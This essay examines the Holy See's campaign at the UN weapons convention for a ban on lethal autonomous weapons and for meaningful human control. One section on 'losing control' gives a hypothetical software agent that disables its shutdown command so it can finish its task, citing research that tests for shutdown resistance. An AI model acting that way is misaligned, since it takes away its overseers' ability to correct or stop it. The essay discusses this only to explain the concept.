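# The Holy See's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons and its demand for human control

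## The Holy See, the UN weapons convention and the meaning of control

Diplomats of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, have argued at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013 that no machine should decide to kill a person. Since 2014 they have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Pope Francis took up the demand, and his successor, Leo XIV, stated it most fully in May 2026 in the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. An encyclical is a papal letter and one of the most authoritative forms of ordinary Catholic teaching.

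Over the same years, AI researchers and some governments have come to worry that people may lose control of AI systems altogether. The Holy See's campaign may be Catholicism's closest engagement with that worry, but this depends a good deal on what "control" means, and diplomats, soldiers and AI researchers use the word differently.

### What the Holy See is and who speaks for it

The Holy See consists of the pope and the offices through which he governs the Church. Vatican City, the small territory in Rome that secures the pope's independence, is a separate legal entity, although newspapers often treat the two as one. The Holy See, rather than Vatican City, exchanges ambassadors with other governments and conducts the Church's diplomacy.

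The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer State at the United Nations since 6 April 1964. The General Assembly's 2004 resolution *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* allows it to join the general debate, reply to other speakers and circulate its own documents. It may not vote or put forward candidates.

The Holy See is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The treaty's official record, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, dates its accession to 22 July 1997. The Holy See (2005) has given the date as 16 June 1997, probably the day it signed the document that reached the UN five weeks later. Because the treaty has its own membership, the Holy See has the same formal standing in CCW meetings as the United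 States, Russia or China, even though it has no vote in the General Assembly. It can propose new rules, and in principle its objection could stop them.

The Holy See's record in the CCW before autonomous weapons came up shows how it tends to use that standing. When it joined in 1997, it called the existing rules on landmines "insufficient and inadequate" and said it had done so to support a total ban on anti-personnel mines. In 2005, when the Holy See decided to accept a new protocol on unexploded munitions, Archbishop Silvano Maria Tomasi told the meeting in Geneva that it would have preferred a stronger one, and appealed again for a moratorium on the use of sub-munitions, the small bomblets that a larger bomb scatters. The Holy See has no arms industry and no soldiers beyond the Swiss Guard, so it has little to trade in a negotiation and relies on argument.

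Most of that argument comes from the Permanent Observer in Geneva, the archbishop who heads the Holy See's mission there. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero held the post in 2025, when he appealed to states not to abandon the landmine treaty (Independent Catholic News, 2025). A second mission, in New York, addresses the General Assembly and its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Its head is also an apostolic nuncio, or papal ambassador. UN News' *Diplomacy of the conscience* describes the mission as using its observer status to go on record about peace and human dignity. Both envoys answer to the pope and quote him, and for Catholics an encyclical carries an authority that no diplomatic statement has.

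### How the weapons convention works

States adopted the CCW in October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. It exists to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or that strike civilians indiscriminately. As UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), the main treaty contains only general provisions, such as how to join and how to negotiate additions. The actual prohibitions are in five protocols, and any party may propose another. UNODA (2025) counted 128 parties to the Convention in March 2025, with these numbers for each protocol:

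| Protocol | Agreed | Subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Weapons that injure by fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| II, as amended | 1996 | Mines, booby traps and similar devices | 107 |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Blinding laser weapons | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Explosive remnants of war | 99 |

The Holy See has accepted all five protocols. Many states have not, and a protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. The United States, for example, accepted the ban on blinding lasers in January 2009, more than thirteen years after the conference that adopted it.

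Adopting a protocol in the first place is harder, because the CCW decides by consensus and a single state can block a decision. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, her account of the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, points out that one state could have blocked even the decision to hold that meeting, a four-day informal discussion. The rule matters here because Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules, as ThePrint reported in March 2026.

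*Killer Robots* (2013), published by the British weapons-law group Article 36, predicted that a treaty would stigmatise autonomous weapons and so discourage even states outside it from building them. If this is right, it may partly explain why a state that wants such weapons would block a protocol it could simply decline to join.

About every five years, the parties hold a Review Conference, where they can open negotiations on new rules. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) made up of CCW states has discussed autonomous weapons between these conferences. The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019, one of which is that existing law applies to these weapons.

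Supporters of a ban most readily cite Protocol IV as a success. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2010) records that the first Review Conference adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which no army had yet used in battle. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the laws of war, called this only the second time in history that a weapon had been banned before its use in battle, after exploding bullets in 1868. The same statement lists the Holy See among the first twenty states to ratify the protocol.

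Protocol IV shows that the CCW can act before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but it fits autonomous weapons less well than its admirers suggest. It covers one narrow class of single-purpose device and leaves armies free to use lasers for other things. Autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a gun turret, and weapons with some autonomy were in service before the CCW debate began.

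### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It searches for radar signals and dives onto the source. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, listed it among the few weapons then deployed that move about and attack without a person approving the specific target. Someone decides to launch the Harpy and where to send it, but not which radar it attacks. The Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, is not autonomous in this sense because its crew command each weapon release from the ground.

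States have not yet agreed on a legal definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the experts revise between sessions, comes closest to providing one. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The experts accepted this wording provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text is final until all of it is agreed.

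Agreeing on a definition is difficult partly because it would determine which weapons any future rule covers. At the 2014 meeting, France wanted to exclude existing automated systems and reserve the term for machines that act unpredictably and adapt to their surroundings. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014) used a broader test, based only on whether a weapon could independently carry out the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Some weapons already in use would meet that test. France has since changed its position. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that the French delegation argued for a wide description, while several delegations stressed that fitting the description would not automatically make a weapon banned.

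The word "lethal" alone has caused a decade of argument. According to the same account, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States all want to keep it. The word matters because a government could argue that a weapon like the Harpy, which targets radar equipment, is not "lethal" in the treaty's sense even when it kills the radar crew. Reaching Critical Will reported that, for the draft of December 2025, the chair of the talks removed a passage defining the word and put back "identify" alongside "select and engage", with an extra clause to address fears that the longer list would leave out some weapons.

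By August 2026 the ICRC (2026) considered the draft description workable and urged states not to weaken it. In September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained one of the description's limits. People planning an attack have determined the group of targets if they have identified a particular enemy formation, but the weapon remains within the description if they give it a category of object and leave it to select which ones to engage. On that reading, the description would cover a Harpy sent to look for radars.

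The way campaigners talk is also open to objection. In 2014 the United States pointed out that weapons do not make decisions; people set criteria, and the machine matches what its sensors detect against them. This seems right as a description of the machinery, and it is a useful caution against imagining that a weapon wants something. But it does not answer the moral complaint, because the person who set the criteria may have had no idea who or what would match them.

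### Distinction and proportionality

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war, governs every weapon, autonomous or not. Two of its rules are central to this debate. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If a mortar team sets up beside an occupied school, for example, distinction permits an attack on the mortar but not on the school. Under proportionality, the attacker must then judge whether the harm to the children whom the blast would probably kill is excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying one mortar.

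In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence thought a machine could in principle apply the rules of distinction and proportionality, though it expected the assessment to be hard to automate. It called letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors "only a small technical step", and judged this lawful if the control system could be shown to apply both rules properly. The ICRC was more sceptical, reporting in 2014 from its own meeting of experts that the necessary judgements were beyond current technology and likely to remain so for the foreseeable future.

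Article 36 objected to how the problem was framed. It argued that nobody can state where the tipping point lies between civilian harm and military advantage, because the proportionality rule requires a moral judgement by someone free to choose otherwise. On this view, there is no correct answer for software to compute. The distinction between the two objections has grown more important with time, because the objection based on what machines cannot do weakens as they improve, whereas Article 36's would still apply to a machine that never misidentified a target.

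At the 2014 meeting the roboticist Ronald Arkin made the opposing case. He called human beings the weakest point in the chain that leads to a strike, and argued that well-designed robots could behave more ethically than soldiers and so save civilian lives. He thought a ban was premature but backed a moratorium. If all that matters is reducing wrongful deaths, and the machines perform as he hopes, his argument is hard to resist. Anyone who still objects must believe, as the Holy See firmly does, that it matters who makes the judgement as well as how it turns out.

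### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In a paper published the following month, Article 36 objected that the promise could be true yet guarantee very little, because every weapon has a human somewhere who sets the limits of its mission. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control, specifically over individual attacks.

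UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the broader idea is older, but they too credit the group with moving it to the centre of the debate. According to Wareham, the idea had become the main point of common ground among the states meeting in Geneva by May 2014.

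Article 36 set three minimum requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and those planning the attack know the target area, why a given object has been proposed as a target, and what the weapon will do there.
- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Pressing a button satisfies only the second of the three requirements. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for CCW delegates, wrote that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. They also argued that control improves when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, and when someone can intervene in time. Much of that depends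 on work done by engineers and trainers long before an attack. Meaningful human control requires a person to understand, judge and answer for each use of force, not merely start or approve it.

The phrase has weaknesses. UNIDIR noted that "meaningful" is subjective, and that some people think good design and reliable performance provide enough control without a person approving each target. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre observed that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed minimum standard. There are also practical problems, such as what happens to control when an enemy jams the radio link. UNIDIR replied that the law of war already relies on terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". That is a fair defence of the phrase as a starting point for negotiation, but it is less help to a commander who needs to know what to do. States have since proposed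 rival wordings.

### Three ways of losing control

People can lose control by delegation, when they hand a decision to a machine or approve its output without judging it. For example, an officer might approve every target her screen proposes, even though the proposals arrive faster than she can check them. She has decided very little, although nothing has malfunctioned and she has approved each target herself. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately, makes this more likely.

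AI researchers describe a similar problem on a larger scale. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competition or strong trust in the systems, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that militaries could grow so dependent on automation that people no longer have meaningful control.

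Loss by unforeseen behaviour happens when a system acts in ways its operators did not foresee and cannot stop in time. Suppose a radar-hunting munition drifts within range of a civilian airport and, following its criteria exactly, attacks the airport's radar because it resembles a military one. In 2014, UNIDIR distinguished between predicting what a system will do and predicting what will result from that action in a particular place. With modern AI, even the first kind of prediction is unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train new models.

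The remaining possibility is loss by resistance, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators do not share and resists their attempts to correct it. For example, a software agent might learn that it is about to be switched off and disable the shutdown command so that it can finish its task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shutdown resistance among the warning signs that researchers now test for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats it as the most serious case because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

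When AI researchers write "loss of control" without explanation, they often mean this last possibility, although usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control", and noted that some experts find this implausible and others likely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether the loss must be hard to reverse. Their own scale runs from "deviation", meaning harm that is relatively easy to contain, up to human extinction. Although the mistaken strike on the airport would be a complete loss of control for the people in the control tower, it would probably rank near the bottom of that scale, because the munition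 destroys itself in the attack and its operators can decline to launch another.

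## The first statements in Geneva, 2013 to 2016

The Holy See first spoke about autonomous weapons at the United Nations on 14 November 2013, when the parties to the CCW met in Geneva to decide whether to take up the subject. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then its Permanent Observer there, supported a French proposal for talks the following year but spoke mostly about drones. Over the next two and a half years, he and his successor expanded his few sentences about machines and moral judgement into a full case for prohibition.

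### From drones to a call for prohibition

Antoine Abi Ghanem, a priest and the mission's disarmament attaché, explained in *Remarks on the Holy See's Statement on Weaponized Drones* (2013) why the statement addressed drones. He wrote that autonomous weapons would have their own talks in 2014, but drones were already killing people and belonged on the UN's agenda too.

In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) asked who is responsible for a violation when the pilot is thousands of miles away, and how anyone can check that a strike was lawful when governments withhold the data. He made one short argument about automated weapons, that a person has an innate capacity to tell right from wrong while a machine has only its programming. He added that even a drone with a human crew could lose "the essential human component", and that the people making the decision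 needed training, good information and enough time to think, so the Holy See was asking for more than a human operator from the start.

The parties agreed to the talks the next day, and Wareham counted 86 governments at the meeting in May 2014. Tomasi gave his first speech devoted to autonomous weapons there. Tomasi (2014), in *Archbishop Tomasi: address to UN weapons convention*, asked whether machines programmed to obey the laws of war could truly replace people in decisions over life and death, and replied, "The answer is no." He said even software that satisfied distinction and proportionality would not be enough, because no person would be meaningfully involved in the killing. The speech also briefly introduced most of the arguments the mission later developed about accountability, easier wars and the spread of the technology.

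Wareham lists the Holy See among five states that called for a ban at that meeting, with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) also dates the Holy See's call to May 2014. Tomasi never used the word "ban", but he urged states to act before the technology spread, as they had done with blinding lasers. The laser protocol is a ban, so the campaigners' reading is fair. The other four states were more direct. Ecuador wanted a protocol against the design and use of the weapons, and Pakistan wanted a new protocol banning them in advance. Egypt, which is not a party to the CCW, proposed a prohibition covering everything from research to use, with a moratorium in the meantime. Cuba added its call on the last day. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom did not join them.

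In November 2014 the parties had to decide whether to continue their talks on autonomous weapons. Tomasi (2014), in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, asked them to renew the mandate and to keep an official record of what delegations said. He thought the subject went beyond the CCW, which deals mainly with humanitarian law, and wanted scientific, cultural, economic and ethical questions considered alongside the military ones. He also returned to the subject of armed drones, saying that agreeing to discuss autonomous weapons did not excuse the parties from discussing the drones already in use.

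The longest document of the period is "The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems – Ethical Questions", which the mission circulated in April 2015. Alice de La Rochefoucauld and Stefano Saldi reprinted it with the mission's other texts in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2017). The paper drew on Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas and the twentieth-century philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to supply the philosophy that the speeches had lacked. It also contained the mission's first explicit request for a prohibition, which would also cover research.

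In April 2016, after Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič had succeeded Tomasi, the mission submitted a shorter working paper, "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", which defined the weapons and set conditions for human control. It also made a new, practical argument that decades of spending on sophisticated weapons had not ended terrorism or urban warfare, and that autonomous weapons would do no better. Jurkovič asked the CCW for a "courageous decision" at its Review Conference that December. The conference instead set up the Group of Governmental Experts.

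### Two treaties made outside the convention

The Holy See had already taken part in two successful campaigns against particular weapons, and both efforts had stalled in the CCW. The Review Conference that adopted the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 closed in May 1996 without agreeing on a landmine ban, although more than 40 states already supported one. Canada then invited the willing states to Ottawa and challenged them to sign a treaty by the end of 1997 (Maslen and Herby, *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, 1998). New rules for the final negotiation, in Oslo, allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus proved impossible and limited voting to states that had endorsed the aim of a ban. The United States asked for an exception to cover Korea, but the other states refused.

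In December 1997, 121 governments signed a ban on landmines. Archbishop Jean-Louis Tauran signed for the Holy See, which also gave $100,000 for mine victims. According to the Vatican Information Service's *Holy See Signs Ban on Land Mines, Offers $100,000 to Victims* (1997), Tauran described the signature as a sign of moral support and an invitation to hesitant countries to reconsider. The Holy See's role was modest, since it had never owned a landmine and had none to destroy.

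The Holy See did much more for the ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter bomblets. Tomasi had asked states in 2005 to stop using them. Human Rights Watch (2007) reported that after CCW states failed in November 2006 to agree even to negotiate on these weapons, Norway announced that it would lead an effort elsewhere. According to the United Nations, the Core Group that led this process consisted of Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Holy See Cluster Munition Ban Policy* credits the Holy See with seeking the strongest possible text. In November 2008, a few weeks before the Oslo signing, the Holy See was also among 25 states that opposed a weaker draft on cluster munitions in the CCW. A campaigner quoted by Human Rights Watch (2008) dismissed that draft as cover for countries unwilling to give the weapons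 up.

The Holy See signed and ratified the new treaty on the same day, 3 December 2008. Archbishop Dominique Mamberti, then in effect the Holy See's foreign minister, called this "a strong political signal" in his *Intervention by the Holy See at the Oslo Conference* (2008). He attributed the treaty's success to a small group of countries with strong convictions, openness to everyone concerned, clear goals and a reasonable deadline. He warned that talks focused on technology or the balance of power risked going on for ever or ending without consensus. The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 have resembled those he warned about.

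The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, so a ban written without the military powers may leave most of the weapons outside it. Campaigners for the treaties could also point to people maimed by mines and bomblets, whereas in 2014 most delegations regarded autonomous weapons as something for the future. Jurkovič saw this as a reason to act early, saying in 2016 that weapons bans had usually come only after great human tragedies and that prevention was the way to break the pattern. But prevention means governments must give up a weapon before they have seen what it does, when there are fewer victims to think about. Between 2013 and 2016 the Holy See put its request to the CCW, the body it had helped to bypass in 2007.

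### The argument from moral judgement

The central argument of these statements, which Pope Francis took to the leaders of the G7 in 2024, can be set out in three lines:

1. Killing in war is lawful only if it rests on a moral judgement about the particular case.
2. Nobody can program moral judgement into a machine.
3. Therefore a machine may not make the decision to kill.

The claim about "lawful" killing is best read as a moral one, that a killing is justified only if someone has judged it to be. At the 2014 meeting Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, denied that humanitarian law requires anything peculiar to human judgement. On his view, a weapon is legal if its use complies with the rules. The mission did not really dispute this on legal grounds. In its 2015 paper it called humanitarian law necessary but insufficient, and noted that people had sometimes used just war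 theory to defend immoral wars.

The Martens Clause, a provision found in several treaties on war, offers one possible legal basis for the moral objection. It says that where no specific rule applies, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Tomasi said in 2013 that automated systems could not comply with the principle of humanity, which seems to appeal to the same idea. Brazil and Mexico relied on the clause explicitly in May 2014. The United States replied that the clause does not by itself prohibit any weapon, and that if it did, the law would change whenever public opinion did. Governments had not settled this disagreement by 2016, so the Holy See could not assume that even a sound moral objection already had legal force.

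The mission based its claim that nobody can program moral judgement on what Aristotle and Aquinas called prudence, the virtue of applying general principles to particular circumstances. According to the mission's 2015 paper, a soldier has to interpret what a rule is for and, at the same time, which features of the people and the situation matter to it. The mission compared the soldier to a judge, who must deal with gaps in the law, vague terms and conflicting rules. A good judge sometimes has to break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit, and the mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules.

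Suppose soldiers have orders to fire on anyone carrying a rifle inside a closed zone. A boy walks out of a house holding a rifle by the barrel, on his way to hand it in. A decent soldier sees that the order was never meant for the boy. A programmer could write an exception for surrendered rifles, but would then need another for a wounded man using a rifle as a crutch, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

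The example works well against software that follows written rules, which is the kind the mission mainly had in mind. The mission also objected that nobody could say which past situations a learning machine should treat as relevant to its future behaviour. In its 2016 paper, it added that a machine able to reprogram itself would still be following rules. These two points are less convincing today than the rest of the argument. Language models learn from examples, and they now interpret vague instructions and recognise exceptions that no programmer wrote down. It is no longer safe to say that machines cannot interpret, though language models also make mistakes that a sensible person would not.

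Tomasi argued in May 2014 that even correct behaviour by a machine would not amount to moral judgement. He said that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, and that nobody can program these qualities. On this view, a machine that spares a boy has produced the right result without anyone having recognised him as a boy. Better software cannot refute this claim, but no test could confirm it either, and a government that cares only about results has little reason to accept it.

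The argument also has a gap between its second and third lines. Even if a machine cannot judge, the officer who launches it can. Israel suggested in 2014 that people could restrict a weapon to a particular territory, target or task, and program it to wait for a human when the situation was unclear. The officer would then make the judgement before the attack, as happens when artillery fires at a position the gunners cannot see. To rule this out, the Holy See needs a further premise, that nobody can make the required judgement in advance. It had some grounds for this premise. Its mission stressed that most wars now take place in cities, where civilians are always present and circumstances change by the minute. The premise is much harder to defend when a ship on an empty sea is protecting itself against missiles.

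### Arkin's robots and frightened soldiers

Ronald Arkin objects to a different part of the case, arguing that well-designed robots could obey the laws of war better than people do. Frightened soldiers fire too early and angry ones take revenge, but a robot has no life of its own to protect and could hold its fire until it was sure. Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, supported much of this argument at the 2014 meeting, observing that a computer will not commit rape and arguing that only human beings can be inhumane.

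Arkin had also proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks a robot's planned attack against encoded rules of war before the weapon fires and blocks the attack if it breaks one. Tomasi was referring to this proposal when he said on 13 May 2014 that an "ethical governor" would not solve the problem even if it worked. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who debated Arkin that afternoon, doubted that it would work. He said that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell soldiers from civilians, and no numerical method for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

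In 2015 the mission answered Arkin's point about emotion. It accepted that soldiers under stress can lose control and commit terrible abuses, but argued that those with thorough training in both the law and human values can do a great deal to reduce the barbarity of war. It said that the presence of people makes room for an unplanned conversation, surrender or act of mercy. It described armed machines as "like psychopaths", insensitive to suffering. Even if programmers taught them to detect distress and imitate sympathy, the mission argued, the machines would not be moved by it. Tomasi had made a related point the year before, citing studies that found people are averse to killing.

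This reply compares the best soldier with an ordinary machine. Arkin's claim was about the soldiers armies actually have, some of whom are badly trained, exhausted or cruel, and the mission cited no evidence about how they behave. Soldiers may spare some civilians out of mercy and kill others out of panic. Which group is larger is a factual question that would be hard to study, and neither side in Geneva had answered it.

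Later in the paper, the mission also replied that defenders of "moral machines" often build in a utilitarian morality, which ranks actions by the total good they produce, because it lends itself to calculation. It added that somebody then has to put a number on each person's value, and that users impressed by the machine's performance forget this was a choice. The warning is good, but it only partly fits Arkin's governor, which works largely by prohibiting actions. The governor does estimate civilian harm, and the mission's question about who sets the numbers is fair there.

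Neither reply addresses the possibility that Arkin is right. Suppose that in some future war autonomous weapons kill 100 civilians where human soldiers would have killed 150. Under a ban, 50 more civilians would die. The United States asked the 2014 ethics session how a reduction in civilian casualties would affect the moral assessment. The Holy See's position implies that the ban should stand, since Tomasi had said that compliance with the law would not be sufficient. He did not say what the families of those 50 people should be told. A defender of the Holy See could answer that some acts are wrong even when they save lives, as most people believe about executing an innocent man to prevent a riot. The mission did not make that comparison, and it would first have to show that letting a machine select a lawful target is also wrong even when it saves lives.

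### Who answers for a wrongful death

Tomasi made an argument from responsibility in May 2014, when he spoke of an "accountability vacuum" that would make it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently to account for violations. Philosophers usually call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held to account for it.

By April 2015 the mission had become more cautious. It now wrote that final responsibility does lie with the authority that put the weapon into action, and quoted a Latin maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. But the authority could always deny responsibility by blaming a software bug, a design fault or a jammed signal. Lawyers already use such technical defences in civil cases. Commanders might then find these weapons attractive, especially for targeted killings, because they expected to escape punishment.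 In 2016 the mission added a psychological point, comparing the users of such weapons to people who are cruel on social networks because they never see the damage they do.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow had worked out the stronger version in secular terms in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He began from the principle that a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He then asked who would be responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned that the system might attack the wrong targets, and if it has since learned from experience they could not foresee. The commander seems a poor candidate too, because the more freely the weapon chooses its targets, the less its choices follow from the commander's orders. That leaves the machine, which we cannot meaningfully punish because it cannot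 suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

His conclusion depends on a demanding idea of autonomy. A Harpy follows fixed criteria, and if it destroys the wrong radar, we can reasonably ask why someone launched it there. Governments have made this argument. According to *Stopping Killer Robots*, Italy said in 2018 that there is no accountability gap so long as responsibility falls on the people who decided to field and activate the weapon. A state could write that rule into its military law now. It could also require every weapon to keep a record that investigators can read, which would remove many of the excuses that the mission feared in 2015.

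Sparrow's problem remains for weapons that learn. A law can blame a commander for a death she could neither foresee nor prevent, but that would make her a scapegoat and do little to prevent the next one. The mission added a difficulty from Catholic moral theology. Under the principle of double effect, an act with a foreseen bad result, such as civilian deaths, can be permissible only if the person intends the good result and not the bad one. A machine has no intentions. The commander who launched it intended something, but perhaps nothing about the people it eventually killed, and it is unclear whether such a general intention is enough.

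### The person on the receiving end

The Holy See often invokes human dignity, but its early statements on autonomous weapons contain little about the dignity of the person killed. They are mainly about the people doing the killing and the qualities they should bring to it. The 2015 paper comes closest to a separate argument about the victim's dignity. In it, the mission cites Levinas's idea that meeting another person face to face awakens conscience, and a weapon "without faces" removes that meeting. Abi Ghanem and Saldi made the point more directly in their editorial to the 2017 volume, writing that for a machine a human being is only a set of numbers, interchangeable with any other object.

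Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out a secular version of the argument in a report on "lethal autonomous robots." He presented it to the Human Rights Council in May 2013, six months before Tomasi's first speech. Heyns argued that machines have neither morality nor mortality and should not hold the power of life and death over people. In his view, somebody should deliberate before taking a life and bear the weight of having taken it. If nobody does, he argued, the killing is arbitrary in a sense that matters to the victim's rights, even when the target was legitimate. He asked states for national moratoria, which was also the most that Arkin would support.

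The argument from dignity is hard to square with the many accepted ways of killing that involve no encounter between killer and victim. Gunners who shell a trench several miles away see no faces, and a soldier who does see his victim's face may still feel hatred. The man in the trench may not die with more dignity than someone selected by a machine. Heyns could reply that at least one person in the chain of command considered the shelling and can be asked to justify it. That seems right, but it makes the argument from dignity depend heavily on the argument from responsibility. Levinas's version is more vulnerable because it would also condemn artillery and bombers. The Holy See was at least consistent here, since it had first raised its objections about remotely piloted drones.

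The mission also made a less philosophical point about civilians who survive. It recalled the siren of the Stuka, the German dive bomber of the Second World War, and the engine noise of the V1 flying bomb, which people on the ground learned to dread. A robot that circles permanently overhead and may choose a target at any moment could be worse. Such a weapon might meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality in every strike and still do serious psychological harm to a whole town. Researchers could investigate this claim, which does not depend on any view about what machines can understand.

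### Easier wars and wider spread

In 2014 Tomasi accepted that a government may legitimately try to protect its own soldiers, but he worried that when one side suffers no casualties and hears no tales of horror, its leaders face fewer political consequences for going to war. The mission added in 2015 that small, expendable surveillance robots could tempt governments into repeated incursions during a crisis and provoke the other side to strike back. It also doubted that a lasting peace was possible while the defeated lived under constant threat from the victor's robots.

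In 2017, Abi Ghanem and Saldi rejected the idea, held by some, that robots will fight one another and spare everyone else. They wrote that armies look for the enemy's weak point, which is always human life, so a side that has lost its machines, or never had any, will attack people.

The argument that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start is plausible, but it has little to do with autonomy. Aircraft and long-range missiles already protect the people who use them, and a Reaper drone's crew is quite safe. If lower risk to soldiers makes war more likely, that supports caution about remote warfare in general better than it supports a ban on one kind of weapon. The argument also implies, uncomfortably, that exposing soldiers to danger is useful because it restrains their governments, and the Holy See did not address this. Nor did the speeches offer evidence that states with weapons that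 are safer for their users start more wars.

On proliferation, Tomasi answered the common defence of military research, that if we do not develop a technology someone else will, by saying that the inventor's advantage never lasts, "from crossbows to drones". He said smaller states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons, but would find them fairly easy to copy once a large state had done so. A year later the mission was more worried about simple devices, because terrorists or criminals could arm the cheap robots already on sale to civilians. In 2016 it cited Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in complexity about every two years. It argued that when a technology advances that quickly, no balance between rivals can hold for long and an arms race becomes permanently unstable.

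A treaty could stop governments from developing the sophisticated systems that others might copy, but it would do less about an armed group that fits explosives to a commercial drone, because the parts have ordinary uses. The Czech Republic told the 2014 meeting that the close links with civilian robotics made it difficult to prohibit research, and suggested banning certain operations instead. The mission's 2015 request for a ban on the research itself looks hard to enforce for the same reason. Tomasi himself had noted in 2014 that military experts who were troubled by delegating the decision to kill still valued robots for bomb disposal and evacuating the wounded.

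### Machines that escape control

One argument in the 2015 paper was that nobody may use an armed robot without an assurance that it will never do something its user has forbidden. The mission wrote that no such assurance is possible, however sophisticated the software. It called using a weapon whose behaviour we cannot completely control "fundamentally immoral" and concluded that completely autonomous robots must be prohibited as such. This argument does not depend on moral judgement, responsibility or dignity.

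The mission gave several reasons for thinking that the assurance is impossible. Complex systems have bugs, and hackers can take them over. It also mentioned logical limits discovered by "theoretical algorithmics", without naming them. It probably meant limits that follow from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Turing's result implies that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever fire at a forbidden target. If such a checker existed, one could take any program, P, and write a second program that simulates P and fires at a forbidden target if P finishes. Checking the second program would then reveal whether P finishes, which no general method can do.

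The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the mission needed. It shows that no single method can check all programs. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular program, written with such a proof in mind, will never issue a particular command. In practice, the greater obstacle is whether the program's classifications match the real objects. A weapon proven to fire only at objects it classifies as tanks could still fire at a tractor if it classified the tractor as a tank.

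"Completely control" is also too strict a standard, because every weapon can malfunction, as Sassòli reminded the 2014 meeting. In its conclusions the mission used the milder phrase "effective control", which is easier to defend. The mission defined an autonomous weapon as an armed system capable of innovating, that is, of adopting behaviour that the responsible user has neither foreseen nor prescribed. Unlike a shell that misses its target, such a system may work perfectly while pursuing tactics that, in the mission's words, human conscience "would not truly have ratified". Of everything in the early texts, this passage comes closest to what AI researchers mean by losing control.

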